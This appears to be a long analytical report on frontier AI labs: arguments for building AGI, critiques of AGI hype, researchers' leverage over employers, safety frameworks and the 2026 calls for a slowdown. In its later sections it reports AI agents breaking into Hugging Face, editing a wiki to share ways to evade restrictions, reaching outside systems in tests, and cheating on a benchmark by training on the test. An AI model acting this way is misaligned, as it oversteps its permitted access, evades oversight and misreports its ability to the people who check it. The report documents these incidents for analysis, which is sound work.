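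The premise that others will build AGI anyway is much more convincing now than when the labs started. DeepMind had almost no serious competition in 2010. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so each lab helped make the premise true for the next. With several American and Chinese companies now near the frontier, Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would mainly give others the lead. But all the companies together, or their governments, might be able to slow AGI even if one company can't stop it. The AI Now Institute objects that the inevitability argument gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". That criticism doesn't fit well with some executives' recent statements. In September 2026 Amodei publicly urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The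 Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Labs' claims to be more careful than their rivals have a poor record. OpenAI began as a careful alternative to Google, but within about five years some of its senior staff had left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both of "gambling with our lives". He is one person, and Anthropic could fall short of his standard and still be safer than its rivals. But OpenAI's removal of its profit cap, and later changes to several labs' safety frameworks, are reasons to doubt that a careful company stays as careful as it was.

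Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, but a safety-minded company doesn't have to build them, because the companies that do could grant access or governments could require it. OpenAI has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and no outsider could have studied the unreleased model that got into Hugging Face. But METR's researchers examined Anthropic's work from inside without training a model of their own.

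The weakest premise is probably that another competitor adds little to the race. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly, by its own account, for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT, which alarmed Google's management so much that they reorganised the company's AI work around competing with it. This supports Anthropic's belief that others would go ahead, but it also shows how much a single company can weaken everyone else's caution. Anthropic's founders had earlier helped to write the scaling laws that persuaded other companies to spend.

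The argument therefore justifies a lab's decision to carry on in 2026 better than its founders' decision to start it. It is also a better reason to lobby for a joint slowdown than to stay silent about one.

### Is it belief or business?

Several critics argue that promises of AGI survive because they bring in money and authority. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which usually peaks and disappoints within a few years, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified later date. Since nobody can check such a promise now, it can keep attracting attention and investment. He thinks venture capital sustains deep hype because investors in start-ups look for a small chance of an enormous return. A vague technology also survives failure better than a narrow one, because a company that promises general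 intelligence can always change its plans, whereas everyone finds out if a new kind of insulin doesn't work.

This explains quite well how a start-up without a product could raise billions. It doesn't fit OpenAI's research targets, which have dates that outsiders can hold the company to, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the first one. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much investors would have put in without the talk of AGI.

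Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's is ten times as long and much more hedged, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but still makes prophecies, presents AGI as the natural next step in history, admits to real risks within a generally hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without mentioning that they sell anything. Barkett concludes that these moves come more from the two companies' position than from either man's personality, and that such essays help give the companies authority over the future they describe.

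The close reading is persuasive, but two essays can't establish the cause. Two people who sincerely expected AGI and ran companies trying to build it would probably write similar essays too. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures may contribute, and that his method can't show whether readers were persuaded. A comparison with essays by the heads of nuclear fusion or biotechnology companies would help show whether the pattern has anything to do with AGI.

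The AI Now Institute's "AGI mythology" concentrates on who benefits from belief in AGI. The institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", so that almost any present harm seems small beside it. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that AGI has a better chance of solving climate change than people do. It adds that warnings of extinction also help the industry by making AI seem all-powerful. That is probably true of some warnings, but people can benefit from a belief without having adopted it for that reason.

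A lab's willingness to give up money or control is better evidence of sincere belief than essays, provided that a believer would be likelier to give them up than someone who only wanted to sell AI. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is probably the best example. The delay gave OpenAI a lead with the public that became extremely valuable, and it brought Anthropic hardly any publicity because few people knew about the chatbot. The original AGI clause is also evidence, because OpenAI risked deterring its biggest investor to keep control of something most people in 2019 thought would never exist.

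Recent sacrifices are harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the release of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security holes. Critics quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic issues AI ‘self-improvement without human intervention' caution* say that the company's warnings also advertise how powerful its products are. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that many people inside Anthropic are "true believers". OpenAI delayed valuable models by pausing training for two weeks, but the pause followed an embarrassing break-in, and almost any company would have tightened its security after that.

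On the other side, OpenAI removed its profit cap once the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and dropped the AGI clause when it wanted to sell through more cloud providers. Three days after filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of pausing frontier AI. Marcus told Outlook Business that this was a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company didn't plan to take. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, mocked Anthropic for wanting the government "to save us from... you". Sacks's argument is weak, since a factory owner can consistently ask for pollution limits on everyone while refusing to be the only one to shut down. Marcus's is stronger, because Anthropic lost nothing by asking.

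The test is limited, though, because someone who sincerely thinks that AGI requires billions of dollars' worth of chips will court investors, sell products and remove whatever frightens investors away, much as a salesman would. Belief seems necessary to explain why these companies exist and why they bet on scale so early, but it explains their later changes of structure less well. The promises that would matter only if AGI arrived were easy to make when AGI seemed remote, and OpenAI gave up two of the most important ones as they became harder to keep.

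### What the goal crowds out

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal", even if the people who pursue it are sincere. They think incentives and luck, rather than merit, often decide which goals a field adopts, and call this a "goal lottery". For example, in the 1980s the industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while most researchers neglected the neural networks that later proved far more useful. They use the term "generality debt" to describe how a developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and whose needs it should meet.

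AGI research makes this worse by concentrating resources, because the work requires more computing power than even the best universities can afford. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would spread those resources over many specific goals and give a bigger role to other disciplines and the people AI affects. They concede that better definitions, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, might help repair AGI as a goal. But they think AGI appeals to people mostly as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped to rescue.

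A better reply is that generality has turned out to be a good way of reaching specific goals. Translation, summarising and answering questions used to need separate systems, and large general models overtook most of them. The history of neural networks can also support either side, since a stubborn minority kept working on an unfashionable general method and was right. This reply is a stronger defence of general models than of AGI as an aim, because a field could build them without trying to match people at everything. But probably no one would have paid for the early large models without believing in something much bigger than better translation.

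DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides of the debate over AGI as a research goal. It had a specific scientific goal and a clear test of success, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and it won Hassabis and Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But DeepMind was founded to build AGI, and that aim evidently didn't prevent it from pursuing a narrower one. Google has since reorganised DeepMind around Gemini, and a team proposing the next AlphaFold would have to compete with Gemini for chips.

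## How much power do researchers have over their employers?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave without explanation, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. A complaint explains the problem, but managers can ignore it. Loyalty, his third term, makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

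Scarcity strengthens both exit and voice. A researcher whom several rivals want to hire can leave at little cost, and an employer who can't replace that researcher has a reason to listen first. Let q be the chance that staff leave if the lab refuses a demand, L the cost to the lab if they do, and C the cost of granting it. A lab that cares only about its own interests should give in when

qL > C

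Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 researchers are each worth $30 million to a lab and there is a 50% chance they will all leave. The expected loss is $300 million. The lab would cancel a $25 million donation to avoid that loss, but it would not delay a new model at a cost of billions. This suggests that researchers will win arguments about contracts, politics and employment terms more often than arguments about how fast to build AI.

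Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. OpenAI presumably lost some of its best critics when a group of its researchers left to found Anthropic. Hirschman also pointed out that people can't escape a public harm by leaving the organisation that causes it, so researchers who fear a catastrophe have a reason to stay and argue.

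### The argument from scarcity

In early 2025, a venture capitalist (apparently Roy Bahat of Bloomberg Beta) argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that lab staff may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history". An AI specialist had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown since, but he thought very few people could advance the frontier. Thousands of people could do most jobs at a company like Airbnb, but work at an AI lab often requires a doctorate that takes years to earn, so labs can't quickly recruit more people.

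He also expected researchers to use this power well, because they hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and know which safety fixes might work. He suggested that they ask for a seat on the board, or for something like the works councils through which employees in some countries advise management.

His argument about scarcity is strong for a few people and weaker for everyone else. By Zeki's count, Anthropic has more than doubled its number of researchers and engineers each year, which it could hardly do if there were only a few hundred candidates. He also thought employees had less incentive than leaders to maximise the share price, but many employees have most of their wealth in their employer's shares. And he has a financial interest in the subject, because investors in start-ups do well when star researchers feel powerful enough to leave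 and found companies, a tradition he praises.

### Google and Project Maven

In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. They warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent, but they didn't threaten to resign together. About a dozen people did quit. In June Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

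In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, JS Tan, a tech-worker organiser, told Smith that public exposure forced Google to give way. It must also have helped that Google had little money at stake. Managers told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, and although leaked emails showed executives hoping it would grow to $250 million a year, Google's parent company took in about $110 billion in 2017.

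The signatories acted more from belief than for money, since none of them stood to gain from cancelling a contract. But their belief was about war and had little to do with AGI. They also showed a kind of loyalty by appealing to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", against its current managers.

The victory didn't last. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Tan said that technology companies had by then grown tired of employees telling them how to run their businesses and had started to retaliate. When Google workers held sit-ins in April 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, the company fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count.

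### The letter that brought back Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and then resign. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days to a mostly new board, which kept one of the directors who had dismissed him.

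The employees' threat to quit was about as strong as such a threat can be, because they had jobs waiting at Microsoft and almost the whole company would have left. It may also have been partly a bluff. Business Insider later reported that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft and that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The sale was in doubt without Altman and went ahead after he returned. But many employees also liked and trusted him, and the signatories accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Money, trust in Altman and concern for the mission all gave employees reason to sign, and more than nine in ten did, so comparing those who signed with those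 who didn't would reveal little about which motive mattered most. The motives would have been easier to separate if Microsoft's offer had been weaker or the share sale had already closed.

A Brookings commentator rightly counts the episode as evidence of researchers' power, but the staff used that power against a board whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit. Employees who can overrule a board can remove a restraint on a lab as easily as they can add one, whether or not the directors were right about Altman.

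### Exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company. He stood to lose $1.7 million in shares he had already earned, according to CoinGeek, and he has said this was most of his family's wealth. When the agreements became public that May, Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and promised to remove it. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises and said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares.

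Kokotajlo's refusal is the clearest example in these cases of belief outweighing money. His former colleagues had more mixed reasons to oppose the terms, which raised safety concerns but also endangered the earnings of everyone who might one day leave, including people who thought AI was perfectly safe. OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping the terms, since a company that competes for staff by offering them shares can't easily defend a right to take those shares back.

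In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to let employees anonymously contact the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Computer Weekly quoted them as saying that they would use such a process first once it existed, but that until then employees should be free to raise their concerns publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, signed in support.

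VentureBeat reported that the signatories thought ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They had a point, since an employee who thinks a training run could end in disaster has no illegal activity to report if the run is legal.

But the signatories didn't threaten to do anything if the companies refused. Only seven of the thirteen gave their names, and none of those seven still worked at OpenAI, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details of what had gone wrong. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, though the signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements.

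Fear of retaliation and concern about AI explain the letter better than money does, because signing could only hurt a person's career at the labs. The labs did not adopt all of its demands. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a general right to go to the press.

### Organising across companies

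A manager can answer almost any demand for caution by pointing out that a rival will go ahead anyway. Employees at several companies could weaken that answer by making the same demand together. Some did this on a small scale in July 2026 with the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and some of them have since tried to build something more permanent.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff went public on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media and urged people who stayed at the labs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. It has kept a low profile since. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, written on Astral Codex Ten after the events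 of October, reports that the Coalition is supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. The group doesn't seem to have won a public concession from any lab.

A separate group, the Tech Workers Coalition, organises across the industry over working conditions and the uses of technology. One of its core organisers, Joshua Carroll, is a Google product manager who became active because of the war in Gaza, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). Workers like him are much easier to replace than the researchers Brookings' commentator had in mind.

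Astral Codex Ten's proposal for researchers has modest legal requirements. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions, two employees who act together over working conditions already have some protection from dismissal. They don't need to win a vote or even call themselves a union. Staffing of safety teams, audits and protection for whistleblowers could count as working conditions. So could recursive self-improvement, since it would automate the researchers' jobs. The essay suggests starting there because colleagues who don't worry about extinction might join.

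Researchers who strike over a purely political demand lose the protection. The essay argues that this hardly matters, because firing dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each would be ruinous. That seems true of a large group of senior researchers, but not of the first two people to sign a list. The Act also excludes supervisors, and so probably many of the senior staff with the most leverage.

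The essay gives the example of "looped transformers", a model design that would make a system's reasoning harder for people to monitor. If OpenAI's managers ordered researchers to build one because Anthropic otherwise would, the researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse the same work. If both groups refused, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one. Agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, although this one might be only borderline legal, according to the essay. The agreement also wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

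Some evidence suggests that staff already influence policy without any formal organisation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation after some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they helped bring about this change, but an OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to the company's observations of its own technology.

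The donation is better evidence of employees' influence, because specific employees had criticised that decision. The bills are harder to attribute to them, because politicians and the public were turning against the industry at the same time, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives had decided to shape regulation they could no longer avoid. Neither concession was expensive, and slowing down a frontier lab would cost far more. Executives said in September that they supported a slowdown, but they had their own reasons to say so.

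### Shares and secrets

Employees' shares give them a financial reason not to leave or complain. Someone who leaves one year into an ordinary four-year share grant gives up three quarters of it. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so even employees with valuable shares can depend on their employer's goodwill. Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares within the next year. Until then, employees have a strong reason to avoid anything that could delay the listing or lower the share price.

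A listing could have the opposite effect later. Once employees are free to sell, those who stayed mainly for the money can leave, and those who worry about AI can speak out at less financial risk. Labs have already loosened some of these ties to compete for staff, for example by letting shares vest sooner. As a more direct incentive, New York's city council is considering giving whistleblowers part of the fines from AI companies that break the law, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). This would help only where a company had broken a law, the same limitation the "Right to Warn" signatories had complained about.

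Confidentiality terms restrict what researchers can say even if they don't care about the money. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

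The three fired OpenAI safety researchers denied being the source of a press report about the company's new, harder-to-monitor model designs. They also wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, found OpenAI's stated reasons weak and different for each person. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings show that working in a scarce speciality at a frontier lab doesn't protect a researcher from being fired. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators, but it didn't rehire them.

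Employees also can't object to plans they don't know about. Wiblin described a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, which gave staff little chance to oppose it. The bill would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one federal court that the danger was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin thinks companies respond to such criticism partly because they fear their own staff will come to see them as the villains.

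Would-be whistleblowers can also misjudge how easily they can be identified. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, companies check how many times each employee opened a leaked document, since people agonising over whether to leak something tend to reread it. Employees who complain internally before leaking are also easy to identify. The essay recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice, including on how to use a threat of resignation to get something specific.

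### Replacements, chips and automated research

A lab can often replace a researcher who resigns on principle with someone who has fewer objections. The Brookings commentator concedes that others will replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas". But the replacements know about the resignation and still want the job, so on average they are probably less worried than the people they replace. If that happens repeatedly, the staff will become less likely to protest with each round of resignations, much as Hirschman feared.

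Managers also decide who gets computing power. Researchers with rare skills can refuse to train a model, but they can't make the company use its chips for other work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received anything close to that. Leike was one of the most respected safety researchers in the world, but his only remaining options were to complain or leave. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

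The last limit on researchers' power is that AI may take over work that few people can now do. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that ordinary tech workers have already lost much of the enormous leverage they had a few years ago, in large part because of AI. Researchers may lose theirs too. At a conference in July, a team presented a benchmark that tests how well AI models can improve other models through further training. The models did somewhat worse than people would, but one of the team, Ben Rank, expected them to catch up by December, The Information reported. The models also tended to use conventional methods and sometimes cheated, for instance by training a model on the test it was about to take.

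Brookings' commentator expected researchers' power to grow with the technology. Astral Codex Ten warns that recursive self-improvement could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year, and that they may never have this much leverage again. Both could be right at different times. While agents still need people to choose problems and rescue failed runs, each researcher directs more work than before, so losing one sets the lab back more. OpenAI's figures on its own agents suggest this was still true in the summer of 2026. Once agents stop needing that help, a strike by researchers would do little to slow the lab.

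## Do labs adopt rivals' safety positions to attract and keep staff?

Anthropic's founders hoped to change other labs by competing with them, a strategy they call a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes it as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety.

Such a race could work through customers, investors or regulators. It could also work through staff, if researchers care about safety, some of them choose employers partly on that basis, and other labs copy the safer lab to avoid losing people. Amodei described this mechanism to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, saying that Anthropic encouraged recruits to explain their decision to the companies they had turned down. Some of those companies then set up their own teams for interpretability, the study of what happens inside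 a model. He thought Anthropic lost an advantage as a result but that the change was good for the field.

Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, sees Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to almost the same job at Anthropic as another case of a lab's safety position influencing where researchers work. The move is decent evidence that a safety position can attract staff. But the hypothesis also requires the lab that loses staff to adopt its rival's safety position, and OpenAI instead disbanded the team Leike had led.

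### When matching pays

A lab deciding whether to match a rival's safety position faces much the same choice as when its own staff make a demand, except that matching may also please customers or governments. Let G be the value of pleasing them, n the number of researchers the lab would lose by not following, v the cost of losing each one, and C the cost of the commitment. A self-interested lab should match if

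G + nv > C

But staff are the deciding factor only if

G < C < G + nv

The following example uses invented numbers. If the lab refused, it would lose 30 researchers at a cost of $5 million each, so nv is $150 million.

| Commitment | Cost (C) | Other benefits (G) | Does the lab match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $20 million | $40 million | Yes, and it would have done so anyway |
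| Give outside evaluators broad access | $100 million | $30 million | Yes, because of staff |
| Delay the next model by three months, alone | $2 billion | $50 million | No |
| The same delay, alongside all rivals | $150 million | $50 million | Yes, because of staff |

A lab gives up little by joining the delay only if its rivals would speed up again as soon as it cheated. Otherwise it would gain a lead by continuing while they slowed down, and joining the delay would mean giving up that lead too.

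A lab that copies a rival's safety commitment only to keep its staff will choose the least restrictive version that satisfies them, so copies should tend to be weaker than the originals. Anthropic's rivals are also under less pressure to copy if the researchers who care most about safety have already moved to Anthropic, because they then have fewer such researchers left to lose.

If a lab copies a rival's safety position to attract or keep staff, the change should come after the rival's, and someone in a position to know should name staff as a reason. They should preferably say so in private, because executives have an obvious motive to tell employees that their opinions matter. The lab should also change something that costs money or is hard to reverse, since a company can often calm its researchers with a statement. The best evidence would be the labs' own records of why people left or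 turned down offers, but no lab publishes these.

### Safety frameworks, 2023 and 2024

A safety framework is a lab's written policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to stop training more capable models if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. Anthropic wrote that it hoped other labs would adopt the idea and begin to compete on safety.

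OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas, including cybersecurity, and barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework, which set "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The three documents have much the same structure, and the order in which they were published fits the matching hypothesis.

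The timing fits government meetings even better. In July 2023 seven companies, including all three labs, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. By August 2024, 16 had done so, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its framework. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. Meta and xAI met that promise in February 2025, just before the deadline. Neither company was known for recruiting people who worried about AI safety, so fear of losing such people can hardly explain why they met it.

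FedScoop covered another example of governments getting labs to move together without one having to copy the other. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before release, and the institute announced both agreements on the same day.

Nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to have named staff retention as a reason for the frameworks. OpenAI's employees had forced Altman's return a month before the Preparedness Framework came out, so managers probably did not think staff were about to leave over a lack of caution.

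METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed much of the thinking behind these policies and advised Anthropic on its own policy. Safety researchers at all three labs knew METR's people and read the same work, so they may have influenced their labs by sharing the idea, without anybody threatening to resign.

Government pressure therefore explains when the labs published frameworks, and Anthropic's example helps to explain what they wrote. That example spread partly through governments. Before Bletchley, British officials listed nine safety practices for AI companies and put "responsible capability scaling" first, a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. This was a kind of race to the top, but much of the pressure came from officials.

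The frameworks also constrained the labs only loosely, because each lab could rewrite its own. Several later weakened theirs. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, an obligation that competition for staff had not created.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic took a much more expensive position in February 2026, when it had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the afternoon of 27 February to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally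 keeps for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked their own leaders to match a rival's safety position by refusing the same government demands. They argued that the government was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. The signers were people their employers wanted to keep, but they didn't threaten to leave.

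On the evening of 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Of the statements in the three cases, this comes closest to fitting the hypothesis, because OpenAI adopted a rival's position within hours and told its employees first. But the next night Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work, business that Anthropic had just lost.

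OpenAI said its agreement respected both limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Critics replied that the contract allowed all lawful uses and defined the limits largely through existing laws and Pentagon policies, and the government can change those policies. Some OpenAI employees publicly criticised the deal. On 2 March Altman announced new wording that banned intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. He admitted the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

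Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March, even after the contract's wording had changed. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received, and said her decision was about principle, not people. Max Schwarzer, who had led OpenAI's post-training research, announced his move to Anthropic the same week the wording changed, but he said that he wanted to return to hands-on research and didn't blame the contract.

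Customers were protesting as well. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI therefore had two reasons to change the contract, and nothing it has published shows which mattered more.

The dispute supports a weak form of the hypothesis. OpenAI's terms moved towards Anthropic's after employees and customers objected, and the change was in a contract, which is harder to take back than a blog post. But OpenAI gave up little by making the change, because the Pentagon accepted it. OpenAI didn't refuse the contract, which would have lost it money and political goodwill. Google's staff had even less success. In April the company reportedly signed a classified agreement allowing any lawful use, just after more than 600 employees had asked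 Pichai to refuse such work.

### Who called for a slowdown first?

The leaders of four rival companies publicly supported slowing AI development on or soon after 12 September 2026. Given the events of the previous weeks, this looks less like very rapid matching of rivals' positions than the dates alone suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of several labs publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
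| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes an essay that supports voluntary slowdowns |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| Later that week | Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down alongside its rivals |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk quickly agree, and Hassabis joins them |

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. OpenAI took up the theme at the end of July, about a week after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said then that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

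The July statement came from lab employees, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. According to Altman, OpenAI had also helped with the wording, which suggests that the company wasn't just giving in to its staff.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) went further than the petition. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had a shared set of safety standards, and he wanted governments or auditors to enforce those standards. A few days later, Altman told his staff almost the same thing, The Irish Times reported, citing two people who were there.

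Altman's position therefore seems to have come from his own chief scientist, or from discussions that included both men, not from Amodei's essay, which hadn't appeared yet. Altman later said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He could have known what Amodei was about to publish, but there is no evidence that he did.

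That week, six employees told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. Altman chose a staff meeting to say that OpenAI was willing to slow down. This is good evidence that he cared what employees thought, but weaker evidence that he feared losing them to a safer company, because employees who agreed with Coxon had no obvious rival to join. Coxon had just left the lab with the strongest reputation for safety and had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

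Alarm among employees of both labs could have influenced both chief executives at about the same time, which would look from outside like one copying the other. The executives may also have needed little persuading. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

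### Incidents, politics and stock listings

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He doesn't mention staff, but few chief executives would write that they had changed policy to stop people resigning, so the omission doesn't prove much. However, his company had called for a pause mechanism three months before Coxon left.

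The incidents fit the timing well. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share ways to evade restrictions. Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during security tests. Before the September essays, both companies paused some training while they investigated.

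The labs were also under political pressure. On 4 September, two days before Pachocki's essay, a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the frontier labs to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Sanders was preparing a bill to ban the creation of superintelligence, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket*. A company that expects strict rules has a reason to propose milder ones first. Axios reported that the New York politician Alex Bores told his followers OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat plans for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting compulsory audits before it promised voluntary ones.

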